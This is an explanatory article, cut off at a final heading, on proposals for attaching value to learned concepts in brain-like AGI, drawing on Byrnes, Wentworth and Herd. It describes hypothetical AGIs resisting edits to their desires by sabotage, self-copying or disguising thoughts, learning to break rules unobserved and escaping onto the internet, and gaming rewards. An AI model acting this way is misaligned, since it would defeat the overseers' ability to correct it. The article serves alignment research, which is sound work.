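# Attaching reward or value to a learned concept in a brain-like AGI

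## How a brain-like AGI would learn, plan and want things

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that could do the full range of intellectual work people do, from inventing new science to founding a company and adapting when the first plan fails. A brain-like AGI would do this with learning algorithms similar to those the human brain uses within a lifetime. Nobody has built one. One family of proposals for making such a system care about the right things starts by letting it learn about the world on its own. It would probably learn a concept of whatever the designers hope it will care about, such as human flourishing or helpfulness. The designers would then find that concept and connect it to the part of the system that determines what it wants.

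Whether this could work depends on the AGI's parts and how they fit together. Much of the vocabulary comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, who published the blog series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* in 2022 and has revised it since. In the series, he argues that the human brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet programmed, and that a brain-like AGI would run something similar.

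### Learning to want a slice of cake

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called reward, and adjusts itself to become more likely to repeat whatever preceded a high reward. Model-based reinforcement learning adds a model of the world, which lets the program predict where an action would lead before taking it. Byrnes uses the term loosely enough to include a child who touches a hot stove once and afterwards avoids it by thinking ahead.

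His running example is prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake of sponge, cream and marzipan. A man first tries a slice and finds it far better than he expected. Two years later, as his birthday approaches, he is dropping hints about it to his family. Four components have to work together to lead from the first bite to the hints.

The man's brain builds most of its *world model* long before he encounters the cake. From birth, it has been predicting what he will see, hear and feel next. What he then perceives is the correct answer, so no teacher has to label anything. His brain learns patterns in the input, then patterns among those patterns, until it has a vast web of connected entries for things like grass, standing up and slices of cake. Each entry is a *concept*, a reusable pattern that is active when he perceives or thinks about a certain kind of thing. The cake concept becomes active when he sees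 a cake in a shop window, and also when he remembers or imagines one. The web represents only how things are and what is likely to follow, so nothing in it makes cake good or bad.

A *planner* uses the world model to come up with one thought after another. Byrnes uses "thought" very broadly, to mean whatever the man is perceiving, remembering, imagining or intending at that moment. The world model allows a great many thoughts but rules some out. For example, the man cannot sincerely think that there is a slice in front of him when the table is bare.

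The *value function*, or critic, gives each thought a positive or negative score, called its *valence*. A thought with high valence persists, leads to further thoughts and can trigger muscle movements. If a thought has negative valence, it stops and the planner tries another.

The last component is the *reward function*. When the man takes his first bite, signals from his tongue reach innate circuits that respond to taste but contain no information about Swedish baking. In an AI, the designers write code that plays the role of these circuits. The man's value function had predicted mild pleasure, but the innate circuits register intense pleasure. This discrepancy changes the value function so that the concepts active at that moment have higher valence afterward. The details of this learning rule cause many problems later.

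From then on, the thought of eating the cake has positive valence, and planning can begin. To use invented numbers, a daydream about cake might score 1, a vague intention to buy one 3, and picking up the phone to ring the bakery 5. Each thought displaces the one with the lower score, so the man ends up on the phone, although nobody ever rewarded him for ringing this bakery. Byrnes suggests that the value function learns early in life that daydreams tend to precede plans and plans tend to precede the real thing, and scores them all accordingly. He admits he has no rigorous account of this step.

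The system judges a plan by its *current* value function, not by the reward the plan would actually bring. Byrnes illustrates this with cocaine, which he has never taken. He knows from reading that it would produce very intense feelings, yet he feels more or less indifferent when he imagines taking it. His world model accurately predicts the experience, but his value function has never been updated by it. The man with the cake was in the same position before his first bite. If asked, he would have said the cake was sure to be delicious, but he felt no particular pull towards it.

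Second, a system can want only what it has a concept of, because goals attach to entries that already exist in its world model. A pattern the man has never conceived of might delight him if he came across it, but he cannot plan to bring it about.

### Two subsystems in the brain

Byrnes maps this scheme onto the brain's anatomy. His "learning subsystem" takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, striatum, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. He says its output is useless at first and becomes useful only through experience. The "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that the genome specifies in some detail, including those for hunger, pain and vomiting.

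The world model and the planner both correspond roughly to the cortex. The value function corresponds to the striatum, a structure deep beneath the cortex. The reward function corresponds to the steering subsystem. Different rewards from their steering subsystems would explain why squirrels come to bury nuts and people come to seek their colleagues' approval, even though their cortices learn in much the same way.

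Byrnes's picture only loosely matches textbook reinforcement learning. In a textbook algorithm, the reward depends on the state of the environment and the action taken. In Byrnes's picture, it can also depend on what the animal is thinking, because the steering subsystem receives simple signals about the current thought from learned predictors that he calls thought assessors. The steering subsystem can also replace the striatum's score with its own. Suppose the man feels sick on the day he means to order a cake for the following week. He knows he will have recovered by then, but the thought of ringing the bakery still feels faintly repulsive, because the circuits registering his nausea also receive signals that the thought leads towards eating.

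This account is Byrnes's own synthesis. He presents it as what he currently believes and doesn't claim that neuroscientists agree. The most contested part is the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, his early 2026 post announcing a revision of the series, he describes the two camps in what he concedes is a caricature. He places the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and the brain theorist Jeff Hawkins broadly on his side. On the other side he places the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum and most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules.

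Adam Marblestone, a neuroscience researcher who commented on drafts of the series, gives a sympathetic account of the theory in Asterisk but still calls it "far from validated in its details". The evidence he cites for it includes a 2023 paper in *Nature* by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if evolution had built a lot of special-purpose circuitry into those regions. The finding is weaker evidence about the cortex, which could have few cell types and still start life with some useful wiring.

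If Pinker is right, evolution could connect rewards to some concepts already built into the cortex. The designers of an AGI whose network starts from random numbers would have no such concepts either way, so the dispute matters less for engineering than it might seem.

### Why the reward function cannot simply name the concept

Designers write the reward function before training begins, which is no obstacle for some goals. A chess program can test for checkmate, and a program that manages money can read a bank balance. Byrnes expects that a reward for increasing a bank balance would work nicely for a while, then fail catastrophically once the system became capable enough to find unintended ways to raise the balance, such as hacking into the bank.

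No line of code measures human flourishing. A system that predicts the human world well will quite likely develop a concept close to it, since so much of what people do depends on how their lives are going. But the concept forms during training, as a pattern of activity in a network whose connections nobody wrote. The designers can't refer to it when they write the reward function, because it doesn't exist yet. Once it has formed, they have to find it among many gigabytes of unlabelled entries.

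The same difficulty arose in evolution. When a dark shape expands in the upper part of a mouse's view, it often means a bird is coming and the mouse should run. The visual cortex of an adult mouse may well contain a pattern for such shapes, but which neurons carry the pattern depends on how that mouse learned. The genome therefore cannot specify a connection from those neurons to the circuit for running away. To trigger escape, mice have a second, cruder visual system, the superior colliculus in the brainstem, which has an innate detector for expanding dark shapes.

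This solution works for birds and perhaps for snakes and faces, but not for shame. Marblestone imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist whose work he admires. He would feel ashamed, and the feeling would come largely from the steering subsystem, which contains no circuit for "scientist" or "professional acquaintance". He treats this as a version of what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem, which is how the symbols in a thinking system get connected to the things they stand for. That people feel shame in such situations is good evidence that brains somehow connect innate reactions to learned concepts, but much weaker evidence that a designer could choose a concept in advance and connect a reaction to it.

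### Editing values and defining reward

Once designers have found a concept, they might attach it in either of two places, which are easier to distinguish with some notation. Let *z* be the activity of the world model at a given moment, or the current thought. The value function turns *z* into a valence, *V*(*z*). Suppose the designers also have a *concept detector*, a readout that turns *z* into a number *d*(*z*) meant to measure how strongly the chosen concept is present.

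They could use *direct value setting*, which means editing the parameters of the value function *V* so that *V*(*z*) is high whenever *d*(*z*) is high, all else being equal, without training it on any reward. In the cake example, a surgeon would find the man's cake concept and strengthen its connections to the critic, and he would wake up wanting a slice without ever having tasted the cake. The effect would be immediate because the system evaluates plans using its current values. Byrnes sketched a plan in 2023 that uses this method, with human flourishing as the concept.

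Or they could define the reward. Here they leave *V* alone and write a reward function that reads the detector, in the simplest case

*r* = *d*(*z*),

where *r* is the reward at that moment. The value function then learns from this reward as it would from any other. The surgeon in this version fits a device that monitors the man's cortex and stimulates his pleasure circuits whenever the cake concept is active. He wakes up wanting nothing new. He comes to want cake over the following weeks, as the device goes off and his value function adjusts, though what exactly he comes to want will depend on whether the device also responds when he merely pictures a slice.

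The code has to exist before the concept does, so in the second route the designers start by writing code that sets reward equal to the output of a detector they haven't built yet. They build the detector after the world model has developed.

The two routes can fail in different ways. Editing *V* changes what the system wants now, but if some other reward function keeps running, later learning may undo the edit. Defining *r* controls the reward the system learns from, but the system may not end up wanting what *r* rewards. It also requires the detector to keep working for as long as learning continues, even as the world model it reads changes. Editing *V* requires the detector, or some other way of locating the concept, only at the time of the edit, but the connection it creates must survive the same changes. Designers could do both, but either route depends on whether *d*(*z*) picks out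 what they meant.

### A hypothesis about future AI

In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, the opening post of his series, Byrnes says that much of the safety research can and must start before AGI code exists. He grants that there is a reasonable case for waiting, because the research will be easier once there is code to run tests on. He forecasts superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, but says it could take more or less time than that.

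Byrnes also expects that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will not get to AGI on their own. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* he proposes a test: founding a company and growing it over some years to a billion dollars of annual revenue, with no human intervention. He judges that the models available when he wrote fell "wildly, comically short". He argues that this is because their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating what people have written, which helps to make them obedient but keeps them from working things out far beyond what people already know.

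Many researchers disagree, Marblestone reports. They think a sufficiently large language model may store enough knowledge to do without continual learning, and may be sophisticated enough internally to do without an explicit world model. If they are right, he writes, Byrnes's picture of the brain has little relevance to AI safety. He notes that the picture overlaps substantially with the proposals of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning who also looks for AGI outside language models.

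No brain-like AGI exists to experiment on, so researchers have to argue from other systems, and how well the comparison holds depends on the question. Language models learn their concepts mainly by prediction, without labels, so trying to locate a concept inside one resembles the task that designers of a brain-like AGI would face. Language models are less useful for studying what happens to values over time, because their knowledge stays fixed after training and, in ordinary use, no separate critic scores each thought as it comes. Byrnes rejects any inference from the good behaviour of language models to that of reinforcement learning agents, because he considers the two profoundly different classes of algorithm.

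Game-playing programs such as DeepMind's MuZero plan with a learned model and a value function. Their worlds are tiny by comparison, though, and their designers can write the rules for winning directly into the reward, so the designers never have to find an unlabelled concept. Animal brains have the right architecture if Byrnes is correct, and they keep learning throughout life. But experimenters can record only some of the neurons involved, and they cannot choose an abstract concept in a mouse's cortex and set its value.

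## The case for setting a concept's value once and protecting it

In 2023, Byrnes sketched the simplest form of direct value setting, a plan to give human flourishing a very high valence. He called it a plan for "mediocre" alignment. By his definition, an AI is aligned when it has the motivations its designers intended. He hoped for a future much better than today's world, but admitted that he didn't have even a vague plan for reaching the best possible future.

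In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes gives his clearest reason for editing a system's values instead of teaching them through reward. As a system learns from reward, its desires fit the reward function more and more closely, including the parts the designers got wrong. If human approval counts towards reward, for instance, the system may come to favour kidnapping people's families to extort approval.

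An AGI has to keep updating its world model to get anything important done, but designers could turn off or restrict updates to its desires. The system would then keep the desires it had at that moment, so designers need to make sure it has a good one by then. Direct value setting does this by manually assigning a value to a learned concept.

### The person who comes to love the moon

To show what such an edit would do, Byrnes imagines a person hearing her greatest hero say that the moon is the best thing there is. She is at an impressionable age, or has perhaps taken a psychedelic, so the remark affects her a hundred times more strongly than it normally would. From then on she loves the moon, spends more evenings looking at it, and collects moon-themed trading cards. She might well volunteer to train for a NASA lunar mission, and she would very much want to stop a supervillain who planned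 to blow up the moon.

On Byrnes's account, only the valence of her moon concept changed, and her planner came up with these activities using what she already knew about trading cards and NASA. This is attractive to AGI designers because they would not have to foresee every situation the system might face, or write down what flourishing requires in each. They would set one valence and rely on the system's own understanding to connect it to hospitals, friendships and whatever else affects how people's lives go.

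People have feelings about bare concepts, such as the moon, and even argue over which feelings are correct. Byrnes concedes that it is odd to call the moon good, because it is neither an action someone can perform nor a state of the world someone can try to bring about. But he believes the capacity to attach valence to any concept is built into the brain's learning algorithm, so people don't have to acquire it through experience. He thinks future AGIs could plausibly work the same way.

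A clever moon-lover who notices that her passion makes no sense wouldn't necessarily drop it, because reasoning can't replace valence. Byrnes illustrates this with a conversation in which someone insists that you ought to put pebbles in your ears. You ask why, and the person answers that your ears have no pebbles in them and really should. If you keep asking why, the exchange eventually has to reach something that simply strikes you as good or bad. The same is true when you think alone about what to do with your life.

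That argument doesn't settle whether the moon-lover would reason her way out of loving the moon. People do talk themselves out of infatuations, often because the infatuation conflicts with something else they care about, and she has a lifetime of attachments to friends, food and justice. Byrnes therefore claims only that if the moon's valence were high enough relative to all her other valences, it would eventually pull her plans and even her philosophy towards the moon. The designers of an AGI could also weaken the competing valences.

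The story is better evidence about the effects of a change in valence than about whether engineers could make one. Hero worship works through social instincts, which an AGI would lack unless someone built them in. An engineer would instead have to find the right connections in a network and change them.

### How a plan gets its score

For love of the moon to make a trading card attractive, valence must spread from a concept to the thoughts that contain it. Byrnes proposes a simple model of how this happens. A thought consists of parts, and its valence is a weighted average of theirs:

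*V*(*z*) = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …

Here *z* is the thought, each *v* is the valence of one part, and each *w* is a weight for how prominent that part is. The weights add up to 1. The thought of a moon poster includes the moon, a poster on a wall and a white circle on a black background. The weight of each part depends on what the person is attending to.

Suppose, as a toy example, that designers have set the valence of human flourishing to 10 and everything else to 0. The thought of recharging its battery then scores 0, so nothing draws the AGI towards the socket. But it can also think of recharging its battery in order to increase human flourishing. If the battery has a weight of 0.7 in that thought and flourishing a weight of 0.3, the score is

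0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.

The AGI prefers the second thought and goes to recharge. It can sincerely think this only if its world model predicts that a full battery will help people flourish, so its beliefs about cause and effect limit which plans can gain positive valence from their link to flourishing.

The same arithmetic explains why the moon-lover's new valence has to be high compared with her old ones. Suppose joining the lunar mission means leaving her family for years, which has a valence of −8, and she weights the moon and her family equally. If the moon's valence is 10, the plan scores 1 and she applies. If it is 4, the plan scores −2 and she stays home.

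However, a weighted average can't fully explain how the value function scores thoughts. In the battery example, a daydream only about flourishing would score 10 and beat the plan to recharge. The value function must somehow have learned to rate plans above daydreams, as in the case of the man who daydreams about cake.

The formula also gives the wrong result for the supervillain. The thought of blowing up the moon contains the moon, so the formula would make that thought attractive. Byrnes suggests that the thought has two steps, with the moon present in the first and absent in the second, and that the value function responds to the change. For example, a fall in value from 10 to 0 would register as bad. He loosely compares this to temporal difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that uses the change in predicted value from one moment to the next. He leaves out the details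 and says he is still a little unsure of them. They matter a lot for this plan, because an AGI that loves human flourishing should also be strongly averse to ending it.

### The plan step by step

The designers first train the system only for capability, with plenty of human language in its training data, until it has formed a concept of human flourishing.

They then look for the concept in the network. They might record which neurons are active while the system watches a video in which someone says "human flourishing", then check whether those neurons represent the concept by studying when else they fire and what they connect to. It is a large, separate question whether any such method would find the intended concept, and another whether flourishing is the right concept to choose.

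Next they edit the value function so that this pattern of activity produces an extremely high valence. In his first statement of the plan, Byrnes also sets the valence of everything else to zero as a precaution.

Byrnes soon qualifies this. An omniscient planner could manage with a single valued concept, because it could work out each time that charging the battery serves human flourishing, but this isn't practical for real planners. A person who keeps a to-do list doesn't go over the reasons for it each morning. After the list has helped a few times, the thought of it gains some positive valence of its own, and she keeps using it. Byrnes describes this as caching useful steps, meaning the brain stores a result so it doesn't have to work it out again. An AGI with every other valence set to zero would lose all its stored results at once.

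So Byrnes suggests a gentler version, in which the old valences gradually decay after the edit while the caching process keeps running. Useful habits then acquire new valence, this time because they contribute to human flourishing. He expects a habit to end up with less valence than the goal it serves, which gives him some hope that flourishing will keep the highest valence. But a system with many valued habits could still come to treat some of them as ends in themselves.

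Finally, the designers have to stop later learning from undoing the edit. If they set the value of flourishing to 10 by hand and the reward function never supports that value, the learning process will correct it like any other mistake. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes gives two ways to prevent this. Designers could stop updating desires altogether. He thinks it would be more realistic to patch the updating process so that the desire for flourishing can never fade and no other desire can become comparably strong.

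The gentler version of the plan needs the patch, because a system that never updates its desires can't acquire new habits either. Byrnes thinks the patch need not reduce capability much. A system can do a lot by looking ahead with its world model, without changing what it wants, and any habits it needs could have valences too weak to outweigh flourishing. He doesn't work out how weak they could be before the system becomes clumsy. A habit is useful because it runs without having to be justified each time, and it does this more easily the more valence it has.

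The finished system would judge each thought, including thoughts about its own purpose, by how strongly the thought activated its concept of human flourishing. Byrnes expects that it would refuse to deceive itself about how people were doing, because it would judge any plan to do so by its current values. Beyond that, he finds its behaviour very hard to predict, because its motivations would differ greatly from those of any human or animal, leaving him no point of reference. His hope rests on the analogy with the moon-lover, who would be horrified to see the moon vanish. An AGI that felt the same way about human flourishing would try to preserve it.

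### When to make the edit

The designers have to make the edit after the system understands human flourishing but before it is willing and able to stop them. A system past that point might sabotage their plans, make backup copies of itself or disguise its thoughts.

An AGI could have good reason to resist changes to its desires. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes describes a man who desperately wants to prevent nuclear war and is halfway through a years-long disarmament project. Someone offers him a drug or a meditation workshop that would leave him blissfully at peace with the world as it is. He refuses because he would stop working on the project and it would fail. An AGI that had picked up some other long-term aim during training would have the same reason to refuse. Byrnes calls such resistance a very strong default but not an inevitability, since people are often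 glad, looking back, that their desires changed as they grew older.

After a successful edit, the same reasoning would work in the designers' favour. An AGI that strongly wants people to flourish would expect them to do worse if it stopped caring, so it would help to protect the value the designers had given it. This is an advantage of setting a good value early. But the AGI would protect a mistaken value just as strongly, and the designers might not get a chance to correct it.

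Byrnes hopes the system will understand flourishing long before it becomes dangerous, giving the designers plenty of time to make the edit. As precautions, he suggests keeping the system in a closed environment and running the first stage of training passively, so that it predicts what it observes without taking any actions. A passive system could learn a great deal about people without getting practice at outwitting them. But passive training may not teach the AGI to regard the real world as real and YouTube videos as not, which Byrnes thinks is particularly important. He suspects this might take some training in a robot body, which would slow the project down while less careful competitors continued.

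He doesn't think the timing problem is unsolvable, but he offers no test for telling when the gap has opened or how soon it will close. Seth Herd, another alignment researcher, is less worried. He points out that deep networks improve fairly predictably during training, so designers should be able to pause at a suitable stage, at least until a system starts directing its own learning or improving itself. A brain-like AGI that learned as a child does would start choosing what to explore quite early, so his argument is weaker for the kind of system Byrnes has in mind.

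### Redirecting a search that training produced

Byrnes assumes that programmers write the planner and the value function as separate components. The alignment researcher John Wentworth had made a similar proposal without that assumption in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget the Search* (2022). Wentworth complains that researchers kept proposing elaborate ways to train a safe AI, then adding that these would all work better with excellent interpretability tools, which show what a network's internal activity represents. He argues that with tools that good, one could skip the elaborate scheme and set the AI's goal directly.

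He makes two assumptions. The first is a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the idea that different minds learning about the same world tend to arrive at many of the same concepts. If it holds, the AI will contain some concept that would make a good goal, such as human values or what the user intends. The second is that training will produce a general-purpose search process inside the network, even though nobody programmed one. This process would take in a goal and return a plan for reaching it. The designers then find the concept and the search process, and rewire the search process to take the concept as its goal.

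Wentworth's evidence that such a process can exist comes from people. In the discussion under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he lists tasks that an acquaintance took on over a couple of years, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and dealing with neighbours' complaints about a party. Evolution did not prepare anyone for these specific tasks, but the man could take each one as a goal and work out how to do it. Wentworth concludes that the man's brain must contain a search process that accepts new goals.

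A sceptical reader doubted that trained systems would work this way. A system that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans and pick the best. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the intelligence would lie in whatever suggested those plans, and changing the goal used to choose among them wouldn't change which plans were suggested. Wentworth answered that good search uses shortcuts instead of running through complete plans, and that many shortcuts depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal. In a maze, for example, you can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit as a rough guide to which way to go, and this works for any pair of points in the maze.

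A search process breaks a problem into smaller ones and calls on itself to solve them, so a system working for human flourishing might at some moment be searching for a socket. Wentworth wanted designers to replace only the goal at the top and leave the smaller searches alone. The sceptic conceded that a trained system could have this structure and saw no very strong reason for the method to fail if it did, but he still expected real systems to rely more on skills specific to what they were trained on. He also doubted that anyone could redirect an adult human's search in this way. Wentworth thought it could basically be done, though the result would be someone who pursued a single aim and behaved quite unlike a normal person.

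Another reader objected that an AI whose designers had switched its goal to human values might pursue them much less skilfully than a rival pursued the goal it had trained for. For example, Stockfish, a very strong chess program, combines search with specialised knowledge about how to win, and much of that knowledge would be useless if you told it to have as many pawns as possible at some point in the game. One reply was that this needn't matter if the designers of every relevant AI used the same tools, since the systems would then serve human values inefficiently but well enough.

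The first dispute largely doesn't arise for a brain-like AGI. Byrnes explains in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that he expects beliefs and desires to occupy two separate but connected learned structures, whereas Wentworth expects a single larger one that contains both implicitly. In Byrnes's picture, the designers wrote the search process and know where the value function is, so they only have to find the concept.

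The Stockfish objection still applies to a brain-like AGI, despite the different architecture. The habits whose old valences decay after Byrnes's edit are the equivalent of Stockfish's knowledge about winning, and the AGI would have to replace them. Wentworth's point about mazes suggests that much of what the AGI knew would remain useful, particularly the knowledge in its world model, which the edit doesn't change. Nobody can measure the loss yet because nobody has such a system.

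Wentworth says that retargeting completely eliminates the inner alignment problem, because the designers set the network's internal goal themselves. The inner alignment problem is that a network may end up pursuing a different goal from the one it was trained for, even when designers chose the right one. Designers would still face the outer alignment problem, which is to choose a goal that would be good for a powerful system to pursue.

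He adds that the designers may not find a single concept that matches the goal and might have to compose it from several, as if writing in the AI's internal language. He guesses that "what the user intends" will be easier to express than "human values". Byrnes looks for a single window in which to make the edit, but Wentworth would retarget the system regularly during training, starting when the search process has only partly formed. That reduces the danger of acting too late, but the designers would have to locate the concept repeatedly in a network that was still changing.

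### Choosing a goal instead of building one

In 2024 Herd argued that the two proposals belong to one family, which he calls goal selection from learned knowledge. Most work on aligning neural networks tries to create a goal by rewarding examples of good behaviour. Herd would first let the system learn about the world by whatever method works best, and would then choose its goal from the things it already understands.

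He compares the task to explaining kindness to an alien who shares no language with us. We could show it many scenes of people helping one another, and it might still conclude that we meant something like charity, with a faint sense of disapproval. If we could read its mind, we could wait until it was thinking about kindness and then signal "that!" If the alien instead knew some of our language, we could use the word "kindness", along with other words to make the meaning clear.

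A network can learn more from predicting its next observation than from reward, because it can compare its prediction with a detailed observation, while reward is a single number that measures only how well things went. Herd therefore expects prediction to produce better concepts than reward could, and better concepts should be more likely to apply correctly in new situations. Byrnes similarly describes the brain as learning concepts through prediction and using reward to attach value to them.

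The third approach in Herd's family needs no access to neurons. Developers can build an agent around a language model and state its goal in ordinary words, for example to pursue human flourishing first and make its owner money second. The agent's understanding of those words then determines what it aims at. This approach is the easiest to try, but we can learn little from it about a brain-like AGI, whose value function would not automatically assign high value to a goal that someone typed in.

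One reader objected that reward training might also select goals from learned knowledge. A language model has already learned many concepts by the time developers start rewarding it for good answers, so the reward may just strengthen some of them. Herd agreed, and added that goals chosen this way tend to be poorly specified, something like doing what people like in these contexts. He wondered whether he should have called his approach "explicit goal selection". If both methods select from the same concepts, the advantage of direct value setting must come from the designers' ability to see which concept they are choosing, which depends on how well they can read the network.

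The proposals differ in how much of the system's internals designers must be able to interpret. Wentworth's plan requires tools good enough to find a goal concept and a search process that nobody labelled. Byrnes's plan requires finding only the concept, and he is willing to start with crude methods and check the result. Herd describes an even simpler version of Byrnes's plan, in which designers ask the system to think about human flourishing, freeze it, and strengthen the connections between the active units and the critic. He admits that nobody will ever fully know what a deep network's representations mean, and that what they mean in practice changes if any part of the network keeps learning. He therefore expects developers to keep the ability to correct their AGI, and prefers a goal such as doing what people mean and checking with them first.

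The three also differ in how far they would trust the result. Wentworth doesn't consider retargeting robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target would mean "game over". He recommends it as a baseline for judging other ideas. In 2023 Byrnes said he did not know whether his plan would lead to a good future, but it was the least bad plan he had, and roughly what he would propose if someone published a working algorithm for brain-like AGI the next day. He was still more hopeful than some, including Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who by Byrnes's reading saw at least a 90% chance that designers would get nowhere near their intended goal. By the time of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes had become more pessimistic.

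Herd is the most hopeful about such plans. In 2023 he wrote that he had not yet found a compelling argument that they would fail, though he still put the chance of catastrophe from AI at around 50%. He called them plans only in the sense that "we'll build a bridge of steel beams" is a plan. He and Byrnes both think developers may well try something like this whatever critics conclude, because it is an obvious thing to do with a system that already understands what its designers want.

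## The case for a trained detector whose output serves as reward

Designers could train a detector of the concept and use its output as reward, instead of editing the value function. Byrnes has sketched a version, which he calls lousy, for the concept of human flourishing. The AGI watches many YouTube videos while people label, second by second, the moments that show human flourishing or in which someone says those words. A supervised learning algorithm uses the labels to train a model that scores the AGI's current thought. After deployment, the AGI gets reward in proportion to that score.

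This model would be an artificial thought assessor. According to Byrnes, the human brain has many assessors, which trigger bodily reactions to thoughts. One learns which thoughts tend to come before food and makes the mouth water in advance. Others cause goosebumps or release the stress hormone cortisol. An AGI's programmers could instead train assessors for whatever properties they care about.

### What to look for in a thought

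Byrnes would start with safety. One assessor would check whether the AGI's current plan involves being helpful, and another whether anyone would get hurt. He would use separate assessors for deceiving people and for tampering with the AGI's own code or learning process, because he considers such plans especially likely and dangerous. Another would check whether an ethical human would plausibly carry out the plan. It is meant to catch plans nobody foresaw, since a bizarre plan might break none of the listed prohibitions and still look unlike anything a decent person would do. He doesn't think this last assessor would be enough on its own.

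The assessor for helpfulness might make the others redundant, because a truly helpful AGI wouldn't deceive its supervisor or hurt anyone. Byrnes still prefers separate scores, partly because the designers could then change their relative weights while the system runs.

Other assessors would estimate how well a plan does the task, for example whether it leads to less global warming or a better solar panel. Byrnes says a reward based on these alone would obviously be catastrophic, but using them might be safe if the AGI could only pursue plans that looked both helpful and good for the climate. He isn't sure designers need task assessors at all, since a helpful AGI would work on global warming if its supervisor wanted that.

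He would also train assessors purely for monitoring, perhaps 30,000 of them, one for every word in the dictionary. If the assessor for "poison" became active while the AGI was meant to be designing a solar panel, the programmers would know to investigate. Byrnes guesses that this many assessors might add only 1% to the system's computation. More accurate assessors would need more. He believes that the brain's valence predictor uses orders of magnitude more neurons than its salivation predictor, and is much more accurate as a result. The monitoring scores would not affect the reward, so the AGI would gain nothing directly by changing them.

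### Where the labels come from

After training, the designers could stop providing labels and freeze the assessors. Byrnes isn't sure this would work, because the world model would keep changing while the assessors that read it stayed the same. The AGI might have to go back to labelled videos from time to time. That would also let the designers correct mistakes they noticed after deployment, which is harder if they have set a value once and protected it from change. But they would have to keep producing labels, including for new situations the AGI had begun to think about.

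Labelled videos have another limitation, which Byrnes calls the first-person problem. If someone labels a video of Alice deceiving Bob as deception, the assessor learns to recognise deception between other people, but the designers want the AGI to dislike plans in which the AGI itself deceives someone. Byrnes would be pleased to hear that an AGI disliked being deceptive, but if he heard that it disliked people being deceptive, he would want someone to shut it off before it escaped human control and killed everyone.

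He has no firm solution. Interpretability tools might show how the AGI represents itself, so that designers could put that representation in Alice's place. Human social instincts might also offer a clue, because they somehow turn "everyone in my group of friends is wearing green lipstick" into "I want to wear green lipstick".

The other option is to let the AGI act and have people label what it does. The labels would be about the AGI itself, but some of its actions might be dangerous. People can label only the lies they notice, so the labels would fit "I lied and someone caught me" just as well as "I lied".

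### Combining the scores

With several assessors, the reward can no longer simply be the output *d*(*z*) of one detector. The designers also need a rule *g* for combining the scores:

*r* = *g*(*d*₁(*z*), *d*₂(*z*), …).

Byrnes says adding the scores is probably a bad rule, because a plan could get disastrous scores from nearly every safety assessor and make up for them with an extremely high score from one. He suggests acceptability thresholds, diminishing returns, or both. The toy example below compares these rules for three plans to reduce global warming. Each assessor gives a score of 0 or more, and higher is better.

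| Plan | Honest | Harmless | Less warming | Sum | Sum of square roots | Sum, if both safety scores are at least 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design a better solar panel | 64 | 81 | 49 | 194 | 24 | **194** |
| Exaggerate the danger to win funding | 16 | 81 | 196 | 293 | **27** | rejected |
| Secretly sabotage power stations | 4 | 1 | 400 | **405** | 23 | rejected |

If we add the scores, sabotage wins because its effect on warming is so large that its terrible safety scores hardly count. If we take square roots before adding, each extra point adds less than the one before. Sabotage then comes last, but the dishonest funding campaign comes first. Only the threshold rule selects the solar panel.

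Square roots also fail if one score grows large enough. If sabotage scored 900 for reducing warming instead of 400, its total would rise to 33 and it would win again. A function that levels off at a maximum would prevent this, provided the maximum was low enough. A threshold would also prevent it, however high the task score went, but someone has to choose its level. A threshold of 10 would accept the dishonest campaign, and one set too high would reject every useful plan. Either rule also depends on the assessors being right, and a strong planner may find harmful plans that they score as safe.

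### Why reward a thought?

Byrnes calls rewards "behaviourist" if they depend only on what the agent does or what happens in the world, as in textbook reinforcement learning. He argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that such rewards would teach an AGI to misbehave in secret. For example, suppose an AGI in a laboratory breaks a minor rule to get something it wants, and nobody notices. It learns that it can get what it wants by breaking rules unobserved, so it does this more often and more boldly. Eventually it might copy itself onto the internet and start gathering money and power.

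A reward based on the agent's thoughts could respond to a plan to break a rule, whether or not anyone found out. Byrnes considers rewards of this general type necessary if designers use reinforcement learning at all, but not sufficient. For example, curiosity rewards also depend on what happens inside the agent, and he thinks they make misalignment worse.

To show what a reward for thoughts can do, Byrnes imagines that Omega, an all-powerful being, offers him a button. Pressing it would put an annoying speck of dust in the eye of an alien who lives too far away for any signal to reach us. In return, Omega would permanently protect 100,000 people from HIV. Nobody would ever know, and Byrnes would press the button. Each day Omega returns with a worse deal. By the tenth day, pressing the button would vaporise a planet of billions of happy, peaceful aliens in return for a small bubble tea for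 Byrnes's spouse, and he would refuse.

Both Byrnes and the AGI in the laboratory can do increasingly terrible things without anyone catching them. The AGI gradually learns to do them, but Byrnes doesn't learn to press the button, because he feels bad as soon as he thinks about the aliens suffering. He treats this displeasure as negative reward, just like the pain of stubbing his toe.

### Compassion for people who aren't there

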